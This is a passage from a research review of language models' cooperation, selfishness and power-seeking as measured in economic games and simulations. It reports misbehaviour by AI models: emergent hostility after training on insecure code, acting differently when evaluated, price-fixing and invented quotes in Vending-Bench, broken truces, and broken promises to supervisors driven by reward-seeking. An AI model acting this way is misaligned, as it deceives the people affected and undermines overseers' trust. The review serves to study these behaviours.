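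Tennant and colleagues also trained a selfish model and then switched to moral rewards, which partly undid the selfishness. Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other games, but these were also simple, with two players and two options. *Pedagogical Games* describes a harder test, in which training on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%. This reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, not after training on two-player reciprocity games, so a model that learns to behave well in the prisoner's dilemma may not behave much better in other settings.

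Some moral outlooks may also be easier to teach than others. *MoralReason* (2025) used rewards to teach a model to reason about dilemmas as a utilitarian or as a follower of moral rules, and the model also reasoned this way about dilemmas outside the training set. Virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, was much harder to teach.

### Training on what people actually choose

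Lu and Tennant trained models towards an ideal, but *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to match real people. The researchers collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each experiment as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur. They left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

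Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular experiments.

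Centaur also predicted choices well in economic games and moral decisions that were not in its training data, whereas the original Llama did so less consistently. In another test, using four economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's moves but only 35% of artificial players' moves. Human participants in the original study also found the artificial players harder to predict. Centaur had apparently learned how people behave, which is more specific than learning to spot patterns.

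Centaur, like a base model, has no single level of generosity, and it should predict selfish choices when given the record of a selfish participant. In a well-known learning task, its simulated players varied as people do, with some using one strategy, some another and some a mixture. Cheung and colleagues found neither the omission bias nor the bias towards "no" in Centaur. So further training does not inevitably add these biases, and the chatbot version must have them for reasons that depend in some way on what chatbot training rewards.

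### Narrow training, broad hostility

Post-training can also change a model's apparent motives by accident, as in emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. Marks and colleagues recount that the models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, though the training examples mentioned neither. Training a model to give wrong answers to medical questions can have a similar effect.

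This is some of the best evidence for the persona-inheritance account of power-seeking. The models are unlikely to have learned a habit of gaining power, because the code gave them no practice at it. Strategy is also an unlikely explanation, since saying that you want to rule the world is a poor way to pursue any goal. The models also expressed hostility along with the desire for power, as a villain would. But these were only statements, and a model that talks like a villain might not take power if given the chance.

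Changing the reason for the insecure code can prevent the effect. In experiments published in 2025, Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues kept the same bad behaviour in the training examples but had the user's message explicitly ask for it, a technique known as inoculation prompting. A model trained this way on insecure code did not become broadly hostile. Marks and colleagues explain that insecure code is no longer a sign of malice when the user requests it, because whoever writes it is merely following instructions.

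A less psychological explanation is that when the user asks for insecure code, the model can learn to provide it on request without changing how it answers anything else. If the user doesn't ask for it, training has to change the model's default behaviour. This explains why inoculation works, but not why the uninoculated model starts talking about world domination instead of just writing bad code everywhere. To make that leap to world domination, the model must already associate bad code with malice.

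Lu and colleagues may have unintentionally inoculated their selfish model against becoming hostile in general. The sample instructions they show for this model told it to maximise its expected payoff, so its selfish choices were also obedient. They report that their training improved resistance to attempts to make the model produce harmful answers. If that holds for the selfish version as well as the moral one, training a model to exploit its partners need not make it hostile in general. One could test for inoculation by training two copies of a model to keep everything in the dictator game, instructing only one to maximise its money, and then checking whether the other becomes more spiteful.

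A model's behaviour can also change when it is trained only on descriptions of what an AI does. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then began to add these notes when there were signs that it was being evaluated.

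In the experiment described earlier, Tice and colleagues applied the same idea to the first stage of training. They changed what the model read about AI systems and observed the effect on the later assistant, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between a chatbot and a fictional robot. However, the experiment concerned good and bad behaviour in general, so one that changed only how ambitious the AI characters were would provide better evidence about power-seeking.

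### Selecting a motive or writing a new one

Post-training might select a motive that the base model has already learned to imitate, or it might create a new one. The small amount of training in some of these experiments suggests selection. Training on four hundred examples made GPT-4o exploit every cooperative partner, and so few examples are unlikely to have taught it what selfishness is.

Assistants also show some traits that developers had no reason to reward. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing a Pokémon game, and that its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. These behaviors make more sense as leftovers from the human characters on which the assistant is based than as parts of a character that post-training built from nothing.

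Other results look more like post-training writing new behaviour than selecting an existing character. Neither people nor the base Llama had the chatbot's bias towards "no", so there was no obvious character to select. The selfish GPT-4o's choices are also hard to match to any familiar kind of person, since it often returned money in the trust game but turned down extra points in the ultimatum game. If training had selected a selfish character, its choices should have been more consistent across games, unless the short answers prevented it from working them out.

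To judge whether post-training selected an existing behaviour or created a new one, it is more useful to ask how much it raised the behaviour's odds than whether the base model could already produce it. The formula given earlier only multiplies probabilities that the base model already has, but a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so by the second test nothing could ever count as new. Raising a behaviour from 20% to 90% multiplies its odds by 36. Raising one from one in a million to 90% multiplies them by about nine million, and it is then fair to say that the training created the behaviour.

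By this measure, post-training probably selected equal splitting and reciprocity. Both are common in human play and in writing about it, so post-training would only have to make them more frequent. The larger Llama gave away 92% of the money when facing another AI. People so rarely do this that it probably took a much stronger push from post-training, or came from confusion. Hostility after training on insecure code also looks selected, because it came with a set of attitudes that villains in human writing share.

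Researchers could test these guesses fairly easily on models whose base versions are public. They would give the base model several hundred short character descriptions, have it play the same set of games as each character, and look for a character whose choices match the assistant's in every game. A match with an ordinary description, such as "a polite and helpful colleague", would mean that post-training had little to add. If no description came close, the assistant's social motives would come more from its developers than from the people whose writing it learned from.

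## How step-by-step reasoning changes cooperation

In 2025, two research groups reported that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, cooperate less than ordinary chatbots. Researchers can also prompt an ordinary chatbot to write out its reasoning, which lets them partly separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of reasoning models' extra training.

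### GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado first tested GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, in a one-off public goods game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps or contributes all of them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the four, so a player who contributes loses 50 points, but the group as a whole gains 100.

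GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered straight away. Li and Shirado then had it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before answering. With five or six steps, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33% of trials. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of each choice and compared them. It then allowed for uncertainty and maximised its self-interest, although the rules of the game included no instruction to maximise anything.

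Reflection had a similar effect. Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, and its cooperation fell to about 41%. This is weaker evidence, because an instruction to respond again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Nearly all first answers were to contribute, so changing the answer for any reason would usually have lowered cooperation.

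### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado next compared five pairs of models in six games, with 100 trials of each. The table shows each result first without reasoning, then with it.

| Models | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | Public goods: contributes | Ultimatum: lowest share accepted | Punishes a partner who gave nothing | Punishes a player who took from another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
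| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 10%, 7% | 13%, 4% | 98%, 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 9%, 8% | 100%, 74% | 100%, 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 10%, 22% | 90%, 79% | 95%, 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 20%, 22% | 92%, 74% | 97%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% | 28%, 21% | 96%, 57% | 100%, 59% |

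The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair and every cooperation game, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated little in two of the games, so there was little room for a drop. The Claude and Qwen pairs are the fairest comparisons because each compares one model with thinking off and on. With thinking on, Qwen went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude hardly changed. Reasoning had mixed effects on punishment, with DeepSeek and Claude becoming slightly more willing to punish on someone else's behalf.

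The format may have exaggerated some of these drops. In four of the games, the models chose between Option A and Option B, and Option A was always the choice to cooperate or punish. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked A in 396 of 400 trials. Li and Shirado acknowledge that a model may favour an option because of its position. If reasoning removed a bias towards A, the model would appear to become more selfish. When Affonso shuffled the options in a different set of games, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8% of the time.

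The dictator game avoids this problem because the model names an amount. Giving also fell in this game, but o1 still gave away 42% on average, which is evidence against it having become simply selfish. Its low cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could partly reflect doubt about the other player.

In this version of the dilemma, two cooperators end with 200 points each and two defectors with 100 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 300 and the cooperator gets nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator who gives half has a beta, or guilt weight, of at least 0.5. Suppose a player has a beta of exactly 0.5 and no envy, and believes the other will cooperate with probability p. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 300 − 0.5 × 300 = 150, so cooperating is better only when:

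200p > 150p + 100(1 − p)

This requires p to be above two-thirds, so a player who shares equally as a dictator would defect if it thought the other player had an even chance of defecting. The prompt told the models that the level of trust was uncertain, and a model that reasons might give more weight to that. But doubt about the other player can't explain why Qwen's dictator giving fell from exactly half in every trial to 10% on average.

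Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. They report average earnings of 3,932 points for groups made up only of GPT-4o and 740 for groups made up only of o1. These figures must count only the gains from cooperation, because a group whose members never contributed would still keep the 4,000 points it was given over the ten rounds. Adding those points brings the totals to about 7,900 and 4,700.

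In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, and o1 contributed somewhat more than it did in groups made up only of o1. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

### Free-riding when players can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens per round. In each round, every copy joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members could not. The table shows how much they contributed.

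| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four non-reasoning models at the top all contributed more than the reasoning models, and people in the experiment that inspired this one averaged 18.3. But "free-rider" describes the o1 models much better than o3-mini, which mostly kept giving about half at low and medium effort. o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, while GPT-4o's fell when it wrote more steps. The o3-mini trend is uncertain because the high-effort result comes from a single run. The o1-preview result also comes from a single run.

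DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode in this game, although it contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's trials. How much a non-reasoning model cooperates can therefore depend as much on the game's design as on the model.

The models also relied less on punishment than people did to enforce cooperation. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. If anything, the reasoning models relied on punishment more than the other models, with up to 0.88 punishments per reward compared with at most 0.5.

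### Newer reasoning models

Experiments from 2026 do not show that step-by-step reasoning generally reduces cooperation. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 28.5% to 26.5%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for V3. The difference came from cooperating with defectors, which R1 did 23% of the time, compared with 9% for V3.

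Affonso's non-thinking models also wrote some visible reasoning, so this experiment compares a lot of reasoning with a little. GPT-4o's cooperation had already fallen steeply after five or six reasoning steps, and the little reasoning these models wrote might have lowered their cooperation in the same way.

De Melo and colleagues had language models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% to 57% for three older non-reasoning models. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. The researchers caution that the two generations differ in training and size as well as in reasoning. They also asked the newer models to explain every choice, but didn't ask the older models to do so in the main runs.

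*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) compares Gemini's choices in a prisoner's dilemma at four levels of reasoning effort. Researchers told Gemini how similar its partner was to itself. A similar partner is likely to make the same choice, so cooperating can bring a higher payoff. The researchers calculated that a payoff-maximising player should defect when similarity is below 50% and cooperate when it is above. Gemini behaved much the same at all four levels, but it switched from defecting to cooperating gradually at low effort and sharply at high effort. More reasoning seems to have made it better at identifying when cooperation brings a higher payoff, without making it less cooperative overall.

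Some reasoning models still withhold help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), AI agents could help one another without giving anything up. Arguments for defecting appeared in 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3, but in none of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model.

Models that answer without reasoning don't always cooperate stably either. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no record of earlier rounds, but only 25% of the time when it could see the last 80 rounds. With explicit reasoning turned off, cooperation collapsed erratically and varied greatly between runs, whereas models that reasoned retaliated more systematically.

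The pattern from 2025 therefore holds for o1 and several other models of that period, but not for reasoning models in general.

### Why reasoning might lower cooperation

Economics textbooks analyse these games step by step and usually conclude that a self-interested player should defect, so a model that reasons step by step may reach the same conclusion. In a transcript from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model recognises a "Public Goods Game" and writes that a self-interested player would contribute nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents whose cooperation collapsed, mainly those running o1-mini, appealed to the Nash equilibrium much more often than cooperative agents did.

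This explanation is compatible with the persona-inheritance account. A model might give a quick answer in the character of a helpful assistant and a long analysis in a character more like an economics student. But newer models reliably cooperated in de Melo and colleagues' harmony game, where cooperating always earns more, so they do more than repeat that players should defect.

Training may also teach models to maximise payoffs. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with answers that a computer can check, so a model might learn to look for a single best answer in every task. In a game, that would probably be the choice that earns the most points. Li and Shirado suggest a related cause. Reasoning techniques, they argue, come partly from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

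*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) provides some direct evidence that training can have this effect. After training on economics problems, a small DeepSeek model reached the Nash equilibrium more often in games it had not seen. But economics problems teach that solution fairly directly, so the result doesn't show that training on mathematics or programming would do the same.

Training models to reason can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o had the same parameters whether it wrote one reasoning step or 15. Its training must already have made it likely to argue for keeping the points once it started to analyse the game.

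Another possibility is that reasoning overrides a habit of being agreeable. Li and Shirado suspect that human feedback trained chatbots to give cooperative answers. Qwen's exactly equal splits look like such a habit, since they stopped when it used reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation mostly continued, which suggests that its reasoning included arguments for cooperating.

Affonso's word counts show a similar difference between later models. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words of reasoning, and GPT-5 Nano used it 0.2 times. GPT-5 Nano used "optimal" and "equilibrium" more often. Cooperation may depend more on what a model has learned to consider than on how long it reasons.

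Finally, reasoning may reduce cooperation by correcting mistakes about payoffs. In a sample of its reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B contributed all 20 tokens, partly on the grounds that higher earnings for the project would raise its own payoff. But in a group of seven, each token a player contributes returns only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to that player, before any rewards from others. A model that calculated this might contribute less even if it gave the other players' payoffs as much weight as before.

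Models' written reasoning is only partial evidence for any of these causes. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that one model treated a particular counterpart unusually without clearly mentioning the relevant fact about that counterpart in its reasoning.

### The comparison with fast giving in people

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. *Follow the heart or the head?* recounts that in the 2012 experiment, people played a one-off public goods game, and those who had to decide quickly contributed more than those who had to wait. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports that Rand and colleagues explained this by proposing that cooperating usually benefits people in daily life, so they develop an intuition to cooperate and become selfish only when they reflect.

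Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) found the effect in a game presented as a competition, but not with the standard wording. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (Capraro and Cococcioni, 2016) points out that the ten-second limit in earlier experiments began only after people had read the instructions, so people could think beforehand. When Capraro and Cococcioni applied the limit to the instructions as well, time pressure reduced cooperation.

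*Is intuition really cooperative?* cites Rand's meta-analysis of 27 experiments that manipulated decision time. Researchers outside the original group ran 12 of them, and none of those found that time pressure increased cooperation. The paper reports its own finding that time pressure did increase cooperation, which it describes as the first independent evidence of the effect.

The human effect is therefore too uncertain to show that models inherited it. Even if it is real, it may have different causes in people and models. A person's intuition would come from experience of cooperating, while a chatbot's quick answer may come from training to please its users.

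### Self-interest without control

A model that keeps its 100 points serves its own interest but gains no control over anyone. o1 was also less likely than GPT-4o to give up points to punish others, and Li and Shirado describe it as withdrawing from the group rather than attacking anyone. Their games never offered the models power over other players, so the results can't show whether reasoning makes models seek it.

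o3 came somewhat closer to seeking control in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. It and GPT-5 mini often wrote about "leverage" and "bargaining position", although nothing in the task mentioned a market. Leverage is a way to influence what others do, but o3 may have wanted it only to finish its own work, as the instrumental-convergence account would predict.

The results are better evidence of how stable models' cooperation is. If a few sentences of analysis can make a model stop cooperating, its earlier cooperation is poor evidence of a motive. Its later selfishness is also poor evidence if a different analysis would reverse it. Researchers could test this by having a model write the same number of steps, but about what would happen to the other players. If it cooperated as much as it does without reasoning, the content of the analysis would matter more than its length.

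## Status, dominance and power

Economic games measure selfishness much better than they measure a desire for power. That desire can be for status, meaning a high place in a ranking based on respect, or for control over what people do or get. Status and control often go together, because senior people in an organisation usually control its money and staff. When a person or a language model seeks a higher rank, it may therefore be unclear whether the motive is respect or control.

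### Yielding to a senior partner

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tested whether models respond to rank. Its design comes from a 1972 experiment by Joseph Berger and colleagues, in which pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. They changed their answers more readily if they believed their partner outranked them, although rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

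In Barkett's version, two models read the same film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Barkett then told each model its partner's rank and rating and let it revise its own. A model counted as yielding if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. Each row of the table covers about 500 reviews.

| Pair | Ranks | First model yields | Second model yields |
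|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None mentioned | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

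When two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, were labelled senior and junior, the junior copy yielded 35 percentage points more than the senior copy. Compared with the equal-rank pair, the senior copy yielded about 18 points less and the junior copy 15 points more.

However, the labels were close to orders, because the prompts called the senior model the team leader and stated whose judgment took precedence. When Barkett varied only the models' credentials and expertise in a pilot, the gap was 6 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 nano may therefore have been following an instruction about how much weight to give each rating, whereas Berger's volunteers responded to rank alone.

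Barkett also concludes that real differences in capability affect behaviour more than labels do, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, yielded about three quarters of the time whatever its rank. But when the ranks were equal, the stronger model yielded just as often, and much more often than it did to a copy of itself. If it had recognised its partner as weaker, it should have yielded less.

Barkett's counting method may explain this better. Two copies of the same model will often give a review the same rating, so neither has anything to yield to and both are counted as standing firm. Two different models will disagree more often and so have more chances to yield. If so, the label had no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4.1 nano yielded less whenever the prompt called it senior.

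Either way, the experiment measures deference to rank rather than a desire for high rank, because neither model could choose or improve its position. Barkett warns that status-seeking models might deceive others or resist correction, but a model that defers to whoever the prompt calls senior is showing something closer to obedience, which developers deliberately train.

### Paying for rank

A better test would let a model give up points for rank. Suppose two models have 100 points each, and one of them can give up 10 to become the leader. In one version, the leader divides a bonus of 50 points, which the experimenter would otherwise split equally. A selfish player should give up the 10 points, because it can keep the whole bonus and finish with 140 points instead of 125. In another version, the experimenter always splits the bonus equally and the leader gets only the title. A player that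 still gives up the 10 points must have a motive other than earning points.

That something might be respect, or the model might think that a helpful assistant ought to volunteer. The experimenter could check by calling the position "coordinator" or "player one", and by telling the model that nobody else will learn who holds it. To measure a wish for control, the experimenter could let the leader choose which of two equally profitable tasks the other model does. This is the useless control described in the earlier comparison of explanations, so a purely instrumental reasoner should keep its 10 points.

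Psychologists have long measured people's desire for power by asking about it directly or by scoring the stories people write about pictures. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues put direct questions about it to language models and found that larger models more often chose answers that expressed a wish for resources.

These answers are hard to interpret. Developers have good reason to train assistants to deny wanting power, so a low score may reflect that training. A high score may come from a question that is already worded ambitiously. Andric's experiment also showed that models' ratings of their own altruism hardly predicted their choices, and there is no obvious reason to expect ratings of ambition to predict behavior better. Scoring stories written by models would be even less useful, because a language model can write about an ambitious colleague whenever asked.

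### A vending business told to maximise profit

Long simulated tasks give a model more chances and more reasons to seek power. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a year. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the model that Marks and colleagues describe as fixing prices and lying in negotiations. Futurism reports that it turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. In the competitive version, according to Claude World, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it supplies at markups of 22% to 75%. It also told a supplier that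 other distributors charged 50 to 80 cents for chips, but Inc. reports that it made up these quotes.

All of this served the goal Andon Labs had set. Agreeing on prices prevents a price war, inventing quotes lowers costs, and a rival without stock will pay more. Like the lies that Marks and colleagues describe, this behaviour fits both the instrumental account and a ruthless persona.

Opus 4.6 was also the most cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's games. The two results can be consistent, because sellers in a cartel cooperate with each other at their customers' expense, as in Lu and colleagues' pricing experiment. A tendency to cooperate that looks generous in a two-player game can therefore help sellers gain power over customers.

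Newer Claude models do not show a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their other deception or power-seeking, but also performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the older tactics returned in Claude Fable 5. In competition with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

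TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Opus 5 once recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Its broken truces make it a less reliable partner than Opus 4.6 was in Affonso's games, although breaking a truce can be as profitable as keeping it.

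If planning ability and a profitable opportunity were enough to make a model propose a cartel, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 should also have proposed one when they played Fable 5. They may not have noticed the opportunity, but they almost certainly know about price-fixing. More likely, something else in their training restrained them, much as Thorstad's would-be bank robber holds back for reasons other than money. The instrumental account explains why a model might propose a cartel, but post-training seems to affect whether it does.

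The closest these simulations come to a wish for dominance is Fable 5's plan to make a competitor its wholesale customer and dictate the competitor's prices. The model's reasoning cited both the money it expected to make and the competitor's dependence on supplies that Fable 5 would control. That control would also help Fable 5 make money, so the plan doesn't show a motive to gain control for its own sake.

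A model's deals near the end of the simulated year could show whether it wants only money or also wants control because, as in the last round of a repeated game, little time remains to profit from them later. Suppose the model spends $100 to drive out a rival's other suppliers and can then earn an extra $20 a week from that rival. It recovers the $100 after five weeks. A model that wants only money should stop making such deals once fewer than five weeks remain. If a model knows the date and still makes one in the final week, it is losing $80 to gain control.

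Changing the instructions would also help. "Whatever it takes" suggests a ruthless character as well as a goal, so a model might be playing the part. An experimenter could tell another copy to act as a considerate shopkeeper and maximise the same bank balance. If the copy still planned to make rivals dependent on it, role-play would be a less likely explanation. A large change in behaviour would be evidence against pure instrumental reasoning, unless the new prompt also told the model to put something ahead of profit.

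### Games that are already about power

In Diplomacy, a board game about the control of Europe before the First World War, power-seeking is hard to distinguish from playing to win. Players negotiate in private, make alliances and often betray them, but a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map, so taking territory is the assigned goal. A language model that betrays an ally to capture a centre may only be pursuing that goal. It would be more revealing if a model accepted losses to ruin a beaten ally who could no longer affect the result, though this would test for spite as much as for dominance.

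When a model plays a president in a simulated international crisis, its threats may come from the role rather than from a general desire for power. The model's goal is usually to serve the country's interests, and threats may do that. It was also trained on a great deal of deterrence theory, military history and fiction in which leaders escalate. A controlled comparison would give another copy of the model the same facts and the role of a neutral mediator. If the model made threats only as president, the role would be a better explanation than a general desire for power. If the mediator also tried to control the outcome, for example by withholding information from both sides to make itself indispensable, the role would explain less.

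Alexander Pan and colleagues published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 as an early attempt to measure such behaviour across many situations. It consists of 134 interactive stories in which a player chooses the main character's actions, with labels for harm, deception and power gained. Pan and colleagues found some tension between collecting points and behaving ethically, and could reduce the harm by steering the models. The stories' human writers chose which achievements earned points. If ambitious characters do well in these stories, that may be because writers like to reward them, so even an agent trained only to collect points could be learning about power from people.

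### Unrequested subgoals during training

Researchers can also test the instrumental account by following one model through training. If capable, goal-directed systems tend to seek power, a model should seek it more as training makes it better at reaching goals. Models have resisted shutdown or worked around restrictions in several experiments, but both accounts predict such cases.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released copies from many stages of its post-training. The model was trained first on example answers, then on pairs in which one answer was better than the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which software checks the model's answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests, and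 rewards the correct ones.

Alparslan and colleagues gave the model the same 76 prompts at 16 stages. The prompts offered openings for behaviour nobody had requested, such as copying itself, breaking into computers or hiding what it was doing. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for this kind of reasoning, and the researchers counted responses that scored at least 0.5. The table shows the results for some stages.

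| Stage of training | Responses counted |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preferred answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first stage and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such responses and 3 began to. If each of those 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. In a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, the rate started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

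The peak is less certain than the final fall. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of those from the final model but only 55% of those from step 200, little better than random guessing. The average score also fell from 0.303 to 0.224, much less than the share of responses above the threshold, so some scores must have dropped from just above the threshold to just below it.

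The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also have affected the results. Reasoning models often write longer chains of thought as reinforcement learning goes on. If the later copies reached the limit while still working through a prompt, the judges would have had less to mark, and might have agreed more easily as a result. Repeating the test with a longer limit would show whether the fall is real.

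Even if it is, this tests only a narrow version of the instrumental account. A model solving a mathematics problem cannot make its answer more correct by acquiring money or copying itself, so the training gave it little practice at seeking power. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may instead narrow a model's behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that earn rewards. The version Amodei describes concerns long, varied tasks in which resources do help. OLMo's results count against the idea that reinforcement learning makes any model more inclined to seek power, but they don't show what would happen after a year of training on simulated businesses.

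The responses are also only text, so a model that reasons about copying itself when the prompt is about copying may be continuing a familiar kind of story. The rise from 25% to 38% came before reinforcement learning began, while the model was being trained on preference judgments from people or other models, and planning ability does not obviously explain it.

### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning may teach models to pursue reward, a more specific goal than power. During this training, an automatic process called a grader scores each answer. A model could learn to do what its users want, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking.

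Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simple agent that learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned points. The agent was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A model could also seek reward without hacking, for example if it considered cheating on a programming test, decided that the grader would notice, and so wrote the program properly.

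This second case is hard to detect, because a model aiming to please the grader behaves the same as one aiming to help its users, as long as the grader rewards helpful answers. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed a model's beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts from a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed.

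Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late copy of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They gave each copy a programming task that it needed a certain tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished |
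|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing these beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late copy and about 2 in the early copy. The late copy had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. It became honest when it believed that the grader would reward honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The results were similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

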